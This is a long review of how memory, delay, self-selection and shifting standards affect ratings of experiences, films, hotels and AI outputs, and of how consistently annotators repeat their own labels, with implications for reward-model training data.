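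Of the 985 people in the final dataset, 133 reported no thunder and 111 reported two or three bursts, so about a quarter got the number of bursts wrong. Mistakes were less common when the thunder was loud or long. Some of the 133 probably never noticed the thunder, because the soft version was only about 3 decibels above the background, roughly the smallest difference people can hear. The study has no reports made at the time, so it can't show who failed to notice the thunder and who forgot it.

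The other 741 participants remembered some properties of the sound better than others. Each person heard only one version. Those who heard the loud version rated it 71.7 out of 100 on average, and those who heard the soft one rated it 57. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random listener who heard the loud version would give a higher rating than a random listener who heard the soft one about 70% of the time. This figure also reflects differences between listeners and their equipment, so someone who had heard both versions would probably tell them apart more reliably.

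Participants overestimated how long the sounds lasted. They remembered 15 seconds as about 26 and 45 seconds as about 65, but still remembered the longer sound as longer. Their estimates of when the thunder occurred shifted towards the middle of the film. They placed thunder from minute 30 at minute 41 on average, and thunder from minute 90 at about minute 80. This reduced a 60-minute gap to 38.5 minutes, or 64% of its true size.

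In the illustrative equation for late ratings, k would be about 0.64. If the true answer is minute 90, someone with no idea when the thunder came has more room to guess too early than too late, so guessing may account for much of the shrinkage. The 0.64 applies to the timing of a sound and should not be used as an estimate for ratings of AI outputs.

A user who supervises a coding agent for two hours is in a similar position to these viewers. A brief, inconspicuous mistake halfway through may not affect the final score, and users who notice it may be roughly right about how serious it was but vague about when it happened. That would make it hard for a developer to work out which of the agent's steps went wrong.

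### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

People who judge a whole experience also give some moments more weight than others. *From Experience to Memory* describes the 1993 experiment behind the best-known account of this. Participants watched short, plotless film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. Afterwards they rated each clip as a whole. The most extreme moment and the final moments predicted those ratings best, which led to the peak-end rule:

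remembered rating = w × peak + (1 − w) × end

Here w is the weight of the peak. *All's Bad That Ends Bad* gives the simplest version for unpleasant experiences, in which w is one half, so the remembered rating is the average of the worst moment and the last. The formula has no term for how long the experience lasted. Duration neglect is the finding that length generally plays only a small part in such judgements.

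*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a cold-water experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. In a short trial, participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. A long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15°C, which most people still found painful, though less so. When participants chose which trial to repeat, they tended to pick the long one, even though it added more pain to that of the short one.

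To see which ways of judging lead to that choice, suppose the pain is a constant 8 out of 10 at 14°C and then falls steadily to 6 during the extra 30 seconds.

| Way of judging | Short trial | Long trial | Trial that seems less bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pain (score × seconds) | 480 | 690 | Short |
| Average pain | 8.0 | 7.7 | Long |
| Peak-end rule (w = ½) | 8.0 | 7.0 | Long |

Participants who added up their pain would have chosen the short trial, so the experiment is good evidence for duration neglect. It is weaker evidence for the peak-end rule, because participants who averaged their pain would also have chosen the long trial.

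In studies of painful medical procedures, patients reported their pain during a colonoscopy or kidney stone treatment and later rated the procedure as a whole. According to a summary by Toledo and colleagues, remembered pain correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the final moments, and was largely unrelated to the length of the procedure, which ranged from minutes to more than an hour. But patients with more severe worst pain usually have more pain on average too, so the correlation with worst pain may partly reflect average pain.

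*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. It found a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) for the peak-end effect on overall ratings, and the effect persisted across the conditions examined. It was stronger than the effects of the first episode, the least intense episode, the trend over time and the variability, but comparable to the effect of the plain average over all episodes. Duration had essentially no effect.

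Scharbert and colleagues found that people's happiest report and their last report correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the average of their reports. Either would therefore predict a recalled score even if memory worked by averaging, so a correlation of 0.581 doesn't show that people ignore everything except the peak and the end. The better test is whether the peak and end improve a prediction that already includes the average. In their data, adding both raised the share of variation explained from 45.7% to 48.1% for happiness in general. For the two questions about the past four weeks, the gains were 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points.

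Pain studies outside the laboratory have found similar results. In *Peak and end effects in patients daily recall of pain and fatigue*, by Toledo and colleagues, 97 rheumatology patients rated their current pain and fatigue five or six times a day for 28 days, and also rated each day from memory. The worst and last ratings of the day had small effects on recalled pain and none on recalled fatigue. These ratings explained only 2% to 3% of the variation beyond what the daily average explained.

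The peak-end rule may also stop applying as time passes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which peak and end feelings predicted later evaluations after short delays, but less strongly after longer ones. The change came between three and seven weeks, after which people relied more on general knowledge about the event, roughly as the accessibility model predicts. The rule is therefore more relevant to a score given at the end of a long session than to a survey sent two months later.

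### One score for a whole session

The mental work of a long session with an AI system is more like the task in *Mental effort and discomfort* than like a colonoscopy. People in that study rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding mental task and again for the task as a whole. The average, the peak and the end of the ratings made during the task each helped predict the overall rating, but their total did not. Participants therefore gave extra weight to the peak and the end, but their overall ratings also reflected the rest of the task.

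People who give extra weight to the peak and end of a session when they remember it can reverse their preference between two sessions. Suppose a user rates their frustration from 0 to 10 at five points. In session A the scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8, because the agent works well until its last step fails. In session B they are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3. Session A has the lower average (2.4 against 4.6), but its peak-end score, the mean of the highest and last ratings, is twice as high (8 against 4). A user who gives equal weight to the average and the peak-end score would still remember A as more frustrating (5.2 against 4.3).

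Whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is for. If the last step broke the user's program, the session may well have failed despite its pleasant start, and a score dominated by the ending is a fair measure of that result, though a poor measure of the first four steps. A developer who used the score to train the agent on the entire session would penalize good early work in A and might reward dull early work in B.

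Later ratings of sessions without a dramatic moment should be less distorted. *End-of-visit experience* also describes research on ordinary days in three national samples, in which the best predictor of people's rating of a day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted. How the day ended had little effect. A routine hour of editing emails with an assistant is probably closer to an ordinary day than to an endoscopy, so its final score may be a reasonable summary of its parts.

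### Problems with momentary reports as a standard

All these comparisons treat the momentary report as correct or nearly correct, but Webb and colleagues list reasons to doubt it. Some research finds that people's first few reports in a study are too high, especially for negative feelings, though a later study found this effect small and inconsistent. People also answer faster and less cautiously as the prompts go on. In the four meditation trials, participants answered between 72% and 80% of the prompts on average, and nobody knows how they felt when they didn't answer. If people skip prompts when they are busy or upset, the average of their momentary reports will understate how bad they felt, and an accurate memory of a bad week will look exaggerated.

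Repeated questions might also change the experience or the memory of it, though the evidence so far is fairly reassuring. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that in the 1993 film experiment, people who rated the clips moment by moment gave similar overall ratings to people who did not. In *Asking Too Much?*, children and young people were asked how much pain interfered with their lives, at intervals ranging from weekly to twice daily, and their scores did not depend on how often they were asked. However, that trial had only 14 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

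Asking for an immediate rating could affect later ratings of AI outputs more than asking about pain affects later reports of pain, because people know they are in pain without being asked but may form a verdict on an AI output only when asked for one. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of users for an immediate rating and all of them for a late one.

Rating a text also differs from reporting a symptom because the rater may later learn how the AI's answer turned out, whereas a patient who felt a pain of 6 on Tuesday won't discover on Friday that it was really a 3. Symptom studies therefore isolate the effect of memory fairly well, but they can't show how much of the change in a late AI rating comes from learning the outcome. Most of them also require people to condense dozens of moments into one number. A user rating a single short reply doesn't have to do this, so the exaggeration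 found in weekly pain scores is a better guide to ratings of long sessions, or of an assistant over a month, than to ratings of one answer.

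## Ratings of films and hotels given long after the experience

People often rate films and hotels from memory, weeks or years after the experience. These ratings are the closest large-scale parallel to late ratings of AI outputs, because platforms use them to predict what people will like, much as a developer would use late ratings to train a reward model. The platforms hold millions of ratings, but raters chose what to watch, where to stay and when to leave a rating. An apparent effect of delay may therefore be a difference between people who rate early and people who rate late.

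### Old films and late ratings

Bollen, Graus and Willemsen (2012), in *Remembering the stars?*, looked for an effect of time on ratings in a user study and in records from MovieLens, a website that recommends films to its members. The MovieLens records lack the date on which a member watched a film, so the analysis used the time since the film's release instead. Ratings did not all move in the same direction over time. A later paper by Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, makes the result look simpler by mentioning only that people give lower ratings the longer ago they experienced an item.

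Time since release is a weak stand-in for time since viewing. Someone who saw *Casablanca* for the first time last night and rates it today has waited one day, but the analysis would count decades. Ratings of an old film come from both recent viewers and people who saw it in their youth.

Netflix's records have the same weakness. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analysed more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films and found that older films received higher ratings. This may be because people remember films more fondly as time passes, but other things were changing too. In early 2004 the average rating on Netflix jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6, far too suddenly for forgetting to explain.

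Changes like this can reverse a result. *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, a study of book reviews, found that ratings seem to fall the longer a book has been available, but rise once the analysis controls for calendar date.

### Who is still rating

A forum post, *Simple theory of IMDB bias*, offers an explanation for the high scores of old films that doesn't depend on memories changing. All sorts of people see a new film and vote soon afterwards, including many who are not fans of the genre. Votes on an old film come mostly from fans who watched it recently or people with especially good memories of it. People who saw it years ago and barely remember it seldom vote. The old films that people still watch and rate are also likely to be the better ones of their time.

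An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people see a film, and half think it deserves 5 stars and half think it deserves 2. In the first week, 40 people from each group rate it, for an average of 3.5. Over the next year, ten more of the people who liked it rate it, but only two more of those who didn't. The late ratings average 4.5, one star higher, although nobody has changed their mind or forgotten anything.

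People are also good at predicting which films they will like, so if they choose films based on those predictions, they will mostly rate films they like. MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 551 of these guesses, each followed by the member's actual rating at least a day later. The guesses and ratings correlated at 0.69. When a member later gave two films different ratings, the guesses had put them in the right order 72% of the time.

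Some members said they had not seen a film that they had rated years earlier. Their guesses correlated with the old ratings at 0.67, almost as high as the correlation for films that were new to them. A few of these members may have clicked the wrong button or remembered more than they realized. But if most had forgotten the film, they came close to their old ratings using little more than their general taste and what they knew about the film. A late rating that agrees with an early one is therefore poor evidence that the rater remembers the item.

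How well people can rate something before experiencing it probably depends on how much information they have. Loepp and colleagues asked 21 people to rate three short films from descriptions and posters, then again after watching them, and the average rating hardly changed. Another 21 people rated songs from little more than the title, artist and album cover. Their ratings rose by 0.59 points on a five-point scale after they listened to the songs.

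### Hotel reviews

Hotel reviews are better evidence than film ratings because they include the date of the stay. In *The Impact of Temporal Distance on Online Ratings*, Wei, Bi and Han (2026) collected 753,806 TripAdvisor reviews of 544 New York hotels and measured, to the nearest month, how long each guest had waited before posting. They found that guests who waited longer gave higher ratings, even after adjusting for the hotel, the type of trip and the reviewer's experience on the site. They attribute a rise of about 0.025 points to memory. That can matter to a hotel, because its nearest competitor in the ranking is on average only 0.0095 points away, but it is tiny compared with the difference between a good stay and a bad one.

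Wei and colleagues treat satisfaction as the difference between how good a stay seemed and how good the guest expected it to be. They argue that guests remember both as higher over time. Guests soon forget specific annoyances, such as a shower with no hot water, but retain general impressions, such as "comfortable", which is consistent with negative feelings fading faster than positive ones. They also remember their expectations as higher, because they think of the romantic weekend they had planned rather than its price. If a guest remembers the stay as 0.5 points better and the expectations as 0.3 points higher, satisfaction rises by 0.2.

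The wording of the reviews gives this account some support. Guests who posted later used more abstract words, and more abstract reviews tended to have higher ratings. But people who put off writing a review may put less effort into it, which could make their wording vaguer for reasons unrelated to memory.

The study also reports a U-shaped effect of delay. The U describes how much each extra month adds to a rating, not the rating itself. Each month adds a lot at first, less in the middle and more again later. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rating rises from 3.0 to 3.8 in the first month, then slowly to 3.9, and reaches 4.2 some time after six months. The effect in the data is far smaller.

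Rapid forgetting of bad details would explain the early rise. But forgetting is normally fast at first and then slow, so it would not make ratings rise faster again later. Wei and colleagues suggest that the later rise occurs because guests fill the gaps in their memory with favorable generalizations. Self-selection could also explain it, because guests who review a hotel more than six months after leaving are unusual.

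Late ratings also varied less than early ones. The illustrative equation for late ratings predicts this if people retain only part of the difference between an item and their general expectation. Self-selection could also reduce the variation. In the invented film example, the standard deviation falls from 1.5 stars in the first week to 1.1 among the late raters, only because few of the people who disliked the film rate it late.

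Wei and colleagues tried to rule out self-selection. In one analysis they predicted each guest's delay from how long the same person had usually waited before reviewing other hotels. This reduces bias from events during a particular stay that affected the timing, such as a problem that made guests angry enough to post at once, but not bias from habitual late posters being more generous. It also requires guests with at least two reviews, who made up only 11% of the total. Another analysis matched early and late reviews on recorded characteristics, but this cannot balance anything the website did not record. The pattern also appeared in 987,896 Booking.com reviews with daily dates, but those guests also chose when to post.

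*Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) treats selection and memory as competing explanations for the surplus of very high and very low ratings on many platforms. There is also some doubt about whether bad experiences soften with time. *Reviewing from a Distance* (Neumann, Gutt and Kundisch) points to a theory that distance helps people reflect on a bad experience more honestly, which might keep low ratings low.

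### An experiment with random delays

Wei and colleagues assigned the delay at random so that raters could not choose it themselves. In their study, 190 people read a description of a hotel stay and then reviewed it immediately or after 3, 7 or 10 days. Those who waited remembered both the stay and their expectations more favorably. The shift was larger for the stay, and satisfaction rose.

This is the best evidence in the study that delay itself raises ratings, but only 127 people remained in the analysis. If people who disliked the hotel, or the task, were more likely to drop out of the groups that had to wait, self-selection would again bias the ratings. Ten days is also too short to test for a U-shape that develops over months.

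The experiment supports the direction of the effect found on TripAdvisor but was too small to confirm its size. With about 32 people in each group and a typical spread of one point in their ratings, chance alone would shift the difference between two groups by around 0.25 points, ten times the rise in the hotel data. Its participants were remembering a text, though, which is closer to remembering a chatbot's answer than remembering a real hotel stay would be.

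### How much ratings vary anyway

Chen and colleagues note that the same person will rate the same film differently on different occasions. Xavier Amatriain and colleagues measured this in 2009 by asking people to rate the same films in several rounds. The root-mean-square error between rounds, a kind of average difference that gives extra weight to large changes, was between 0.557 and 0.8156 stars. If every change were exactly one star, people would have changed between 31% and 67% of their ratings.

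This ordinary inconsistency is 22 to 33 times as large as the rise in the hotel data, so a single guest's rating going from 3 to 4 would be almost no evidence of memory bias. Even if the same people rated the same items twice, researchers would need roughly 2,000 to 4,300 repeated ratings for an average rise of 0.025 to be twice its standard error.

Raters can also change what they mean by a given number of stars. Koren describes a user who once gave 3 stars to mean "neutral" and now gives 3 to mean "disappointing". Such a user could remember a film perfectly and still give it a different score than before.

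### A choice experiment that could not detect forgetting

Reward models mostly learn from choices, so it matters whether choices become less consistent as memory fades. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021), in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, showed 77 people a colored cube for five seconds, made them wait for up to 30 seconds, and then asked which of five other cubes had the most similar orientation. A cube that matched better along one axis matched worse along the other, so there was no correct answer, but a consistent person would weigh the two axes the same way throughout.

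A separate task confirmed that longer waits blurred people's memory of the cube, but their choices did not become less consistent. The results were about 21 times more probable if waiting made no difference than if it reduced consistency.

This is weak evidence that choices survive forgetting, because the participants' median consistency was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than that of simulated participants who chose at random. A person's consistency in one set of 20 choices also had no relation to their consistency in the other (a correlation of −0.03). The cubes were probably too alike to tell apart, since neighboring options differed by less than people's average error when they reproduced an orientation from memory. Forgetting could not have made choices that were already random any less consistent, so the experiment doesn't show how forgetting affects choices that people can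 make reliably.

A developer could make the same mistake with AI outputs. If the two answers in each pair are nearly equal, annotators will choose almost at random from the start, and a month's delay will seem harmless. Nitsch and Kalenscher also describe a study of people aged 65 and over that avoided the problem by using foods. Participants with poorer memory more often chose a food they had rated lower over one they had rated higher, though their choices were no more likely to contradict one another. Some other difference between participants with poorer and better memory could explain the result.

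### What carries over to AI outputs

Self-selection probably affects late ratings from ordinary users of AI products. A programmer whose AI-written script still works a month later may return to the conversation and rate it, while one who deleted a bad script has little reason to. The late ratings would then be higher even if every user remembered perfectly. Paid annotators are less prone to this because the developer decides what they rate and when, although some may still quit before a second round.

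A small, general rise in ratings like the one in the hotel data would matter mainly when a developer compares early scores with late ones. Even then, differences between early and late respondents could easily affect the scores more than memory does.

Developers should also distinguish ratings given long after the experience from ratings given long ago. Koren tried giving old Netflix ratings less weight, but predictions were best when the old ratings kept their full weight. People may have given many of those ratings soon after watching, so the result does not show that ratings from memory are harmless.

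The size of the hotel effect is a poor guide to ratings of AI outputs. People stay in few hotels, but may have dozens of similar exchanges with an assistant in a week and mix them up later. They can also reread an old answer in full, but cannot go through a past hotel stay again. In the song study by Loepp and colleagues, one participant knew a song but could remember and rate it only after hearing it.

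Hotel guests also know by the time they leave whether the shower worked, so what they learn later matters less to their ratings than it does for someone who asks an assistant for tax advice. Assigning delays at random would remove self-selection from ratings of that advice, but the average score could still change because users forget the advice or because they learn whether it was right, for example from a tax office letter.

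## Do annotators repeat their own ratings of AI outputs?

People often judge the same AI output differently on two occasions, even when they can see it both times and have learned nothing new about it. Researchers have to allow for this inconsistency when they measure how much forgetting harms late ratings. Suppose one group of annotators chooses between two answers from memory after a month, and 65% of their choices match their original ones. A second group also waits a month but sees the answers again, and 70% of their choices match. Working from memory then accounts for about 5 of the first group's 35 percentage points of mismatches, and the other 30 would have occurred even with the answers in view.

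Both groups have to wait equally long, because moods, standards and skills also change over time. The studies below give a figure only for the second group, since their annotators could see the material each time they rated it. Some studies cover AI outputs, and others cover tweets, hate speech or ancient myths.

### Preferences repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the most direct figure for preference data. It studied whether people prefer an assistant's answers when the assistant can use stored information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and only one answer in each pair used such information. They could call either answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred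 the same answer 68.0% of the time.

| First choice | Pairs judged again | Same answer preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 34 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 51 | 68.0% |

The table contains no pairs that people first rated about the same. Such ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main data, so 75 randomly chosen pairs would almost certainly have included some, and the researchers probably left them out. They do not say how they counted ties in the second session, but a match meant preferring the same answer twice, so a tie presumably counted as a mismatch. If 18% of the second answers were ties, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches, and people who chose an answer in both sessions would have chosen the same one about 83% of the time. The difference between ties and reversed choices matters for a reward model because developers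 can leave ties out of training, whereas a reversed choice pushes the rewards in the opposite direction.

With 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the range is probably wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The difference in the table between strong and weak preferences is also uncertain, since one that large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength had no effect, though it makes sense that people stick to strong preferences more than weak ones.

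The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" choices. Its accuracy was 72.8%, which they describe as approaching the annotators' 73.9% consistency. A model that correctly predicted the annotators' settled preferences could score above 73.9%, because a mismatch can come from a slip in either of a person's two choices, so the share of single choices that go against a settled preference is lower than the share of mismatches.

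The 68% might be lower for answers that are more alike, because the researchers selected pairs with substantial differences. The questions also came from past conversations, so users made even their first judgment after they had originally needed an answer. The 68% therefore doesn't include any change between a user's reaction during a conversation and that first judgment.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM

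In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing datasets for cases where an annotator had happened to rate nearly the same item twice. In one dataset, PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 such pairs in it, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found the pairs by comparing prompts, so some of the responses may have deserved different scores.

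The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 547 of them differing by less than 15. For both to be true, the other 136 pairs would have to differ by around 60 points or more on average. One of the figures is probably wrong or covers a different set of pairs.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator saw an AI system answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Across the 44 cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average.

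These 44 cases can't show how often annotators contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues took them only from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, which left out exact repeats with similar scores. Forty-four large differences would be an inconsistency rate of 88% if annotators had rated 50 identical exchanges twice, but 10% if they had rated 440.

The cases are more useful for showing why people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of them to non-attitudes, where the annotator had no real opinion but gave a score anyway, as with the greeting. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification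 relied partly on how trivial the content was, so the finding that trivial messages produced only non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

Carelessness could also explain some cases. One annotator rated a response that only repeated the prompt 47 one time and 1 the other, and seems not to have read it when giving the 47. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. On a 100-point scale, annotators can also give different numbers for the same opinion, since nobody has told them what a 50 means for a greeting.

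Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that these errors don't cancel out across many annotators, as random errors largely would. Their evidence comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. However, part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the limits of the scale, because a strict annotator who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

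### Steadier raters

Annotators can be much more consistent on other tasks. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two AI responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings of each kind, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point. When different people rated the same pair, their scores for overall similarity were within one point of each other 78.1% of the time.

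The 67% (16 out of 24) reflects far steadier judgments than the similar 68% for preferences, because changing a rating from 3 to 4 hardly changes the verdict. The task was also easier to repeat, since people can check whether two texts make the same points, whereas a preference requires them to weigh, say, clarity against detail. The gap between ratings was also short, with at least 12 other items in between, which take about nine minutes at the annotators' average pace.

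Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two researchers label uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Language models had written some of the papers and probably helped with many others. Some early items reappeared, unmarked, later in the same batch. One annotator repeated their original label on 76% of these and the other on 84%. In a later set, both did so on 80%. The two annotators agreed on 73.6% of the items in the first set and 68.8% in the later one.

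These figures are high partly because both annotators found most uses legitimate. Someone who randomly labelled 9% of the uses annoying and the rest legitimate would repeat 84% of their own labels. Agreement about which uses were annoying is more informative, and on that measure each annotator agreed with themselves far more than with the other. Thumbs-up ratings can have the same problem. If users like 95% of replies, they can repeat most of their ratings without ever disliking the same reply twice.

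### Labels repeated weeks or months later

Researchers rarely check whether text annotators repeat their own labels. In *Consistency is Key* (2023; final version 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported such a check. Fifteen of those did not give enough information to work out the time between the two rounds of labeling, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session.

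The researchers then had sixteen people label 50 items in each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. On average, people repeated 74.2% of their own labels and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. Self-agreement ranged from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether a word referred to something. The rates would probably be higher for typical items, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

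Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree by comparing how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with their own earlier labels. Someone who keeps a label that others reject probably has a different view, while someone who also changes their own label may be facing an ambiguous item. But when two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not predict either kind of agreement, and the experts often disagreed about which category an item belonged in. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that the item was ambiguous.

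A related experiment with a similar result was reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023). In it, 22 people who spoke German and English labelled texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. They repeated 74.5% of their labels on average, but individuals ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match about half the time, so the person at 20% may have misread the options in one round. The group's majority label was more stable, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts.

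Some parts of a judgment are more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the task twice for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's agreement with their own earlier work was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The study covers only one reader and very unusual texts, but if the pattern holds for AI outputs, an annotator who rereads the record of an agent's work after several months might find the same turning points and interpret them differently.

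### Annotators who work at different times

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The researchers examined whether the students' agreement varied with the time between the first and last student's label for each tweet. They found a pattern that is easy to mistake for forgetting.

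| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

With five possible labels, an agreement score of 0.98 means that two students chose the same label about 98% of the time, and 0.65 means about 72%. But each student labelled each tweet only once, with the tweet in view, so the study doesn't test whether students would repeat their own labels or remember their first impressions.

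The gaps between the students' labels for a tweet also grew during the project, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, while agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university, and two of the three students began to give longer runs of the same label, as if labeling without much thought. Being busy could have made the students both spread their work over more days and label less carefully, so agreement could have fallen even if the longer gaps had no effect. Comparing short and long gaps within each batch would help separate these explanations.

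The three annotators may have agreed almost perfectly on 901 tweets simply because they talked about them. To label the same tweet within a minute of each other, they must have been working in step, perhaps side by side. If they discussed the tweets, their labels were not independent. High agreement among annotators who work together may therefore not show that their ratings are accurate.

### Remembering the first answer

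Annotators who remember their first answer can simply repeat it, which inflates agreement, especially at short gaps. A simple equation describes this carry-over:

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × s

Here c is the share of items for which the annotator remembers and repeats the first answer, and s is how often they would give the same answer without remembering it. Suppose s stays at 0.70. If annotators remember 40% of their answers after ten minutes, observed agreement is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82. If they remember none after a month, agreement falls to 0.70, even though their judgments are just as stable.

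Carry-over can make forgetting an output seem more harmful than it is. In the example at the start of this section, choices made from memory after a month matched 65% of the time. That is 5 points lower than for annotators who saw the answers again after a month (70%), but the loss appears to be 17 points when the comparison is with annotators who saw them again after ten minutes (82%).

In these studies, no one asked annotators whether they remembered their first answers, so the evidence that those answers influenced later ones is indirect. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues describe two earlier studies that varied the time between first and repeat answers. In one, people marked which words in a translation corresponded to which words in the original, and their consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale, and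 became less consistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. Fading memories of the first answer would produce this decline, but so would a gradual change in how people judge.

In the hate-speech experiment, by contrast, agreement did not clearly fall further between two and eight weeks, but there were few data points. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran also showed half of the texts in the other language the second time, which should make the exact wording harder to recognize. People repeated 76.9% of these labels, compared with 72.3% when the language stayed the same. Both results suggest that carry-over from the first labels was small after two weeks, at least for a long list of short texts. People might remember how they rated one of their own conversations for much longer.

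Changing how items appear on screen helps detect ratings repeated from memory, but only for some questions. If an annotator remembers choosing the left-hand answer, swapping the two answers will expose this. Qiu and colleagues swapped the responses, but they asked how similar the two were, which doesn't depend on their order, so an annotator who remembered giving a 4 could still repeat it.

### Changing standards

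Annotators' standards can shift while carry-over fades. In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, one annotator called 11.5% of the "rather than" uses from 2026 papers annoying at first, and 17.9% in a later set. The researchers suspect that reading so many examples had made this person more sensitive to the phrase. The other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The hidden repeats did not help detect these changes, because they came from the same batch as the originals.

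The sets also contained different mixtures of papers, and annotators may judge an item more harshly or leniently depending on the other items they see with it. Similarly, as models improve, an answer that impressed an annotator last year may look mediocre after months of reading better ones, even if the annotator remembers it well and has learned nothing about how it turned out.

Practice can also make annotators better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, worked through about 175 others over two weeks, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. The annotators kept only about 65% of their original technique labels. Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent than adolescents,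 parents and teachers.

The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but use of the vague label "liking" fell 25.2% and use of the more specific "labeling" rose 46.4%. Annotators often replaced the first with the second. Random errors would mostly go in both directions, so this looks like a change in standards. Annotators also described consequences in more detail the second time and felt more confident, though confidence alone doesn't show that they were right.

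Markiewicz and colleagues tested whether the later labels were better by using them as examples for a language model. With 30 examples, the overlap between the model's labels and the annotators' labels rose from 0.521 with the earlier labels to 0.536 with the later ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The improvement is small, and the test may have favored the later labels. The researchers scored the model against labels the same annotators gave in the main phase, after a session in which they could ask questions about the task. The later labels also came after that session, but the earlier ones came before it. The later labels may therefore have matched the test better because the annotators had settled on a shared interpretation, whether or not it was more accurate.

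## Users who rate an AI answer again after acting on it

People who act on an AI answer can learn things about it that they couldn't learn by rereading it. To study this, Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave real users BITE, the browser extension in their story about Alice's travel plan.

### Eight users over two weeks

BITE runs in the Chrome browser and monitors conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model checks whether each conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, the user sees a pop-up with a request to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness. Users can ignore the request.

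BITE also scans the emails that the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic as an earlier conversation and shares enough words with it, BITE treats it as a sign that the user may have acted on the answer. BITE then displays the original prompt and answer with a summary of related activity, along with questions about whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

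Eight people aged 18 to 34, most of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart. The paper reports the changes on every scale except helpfulness.

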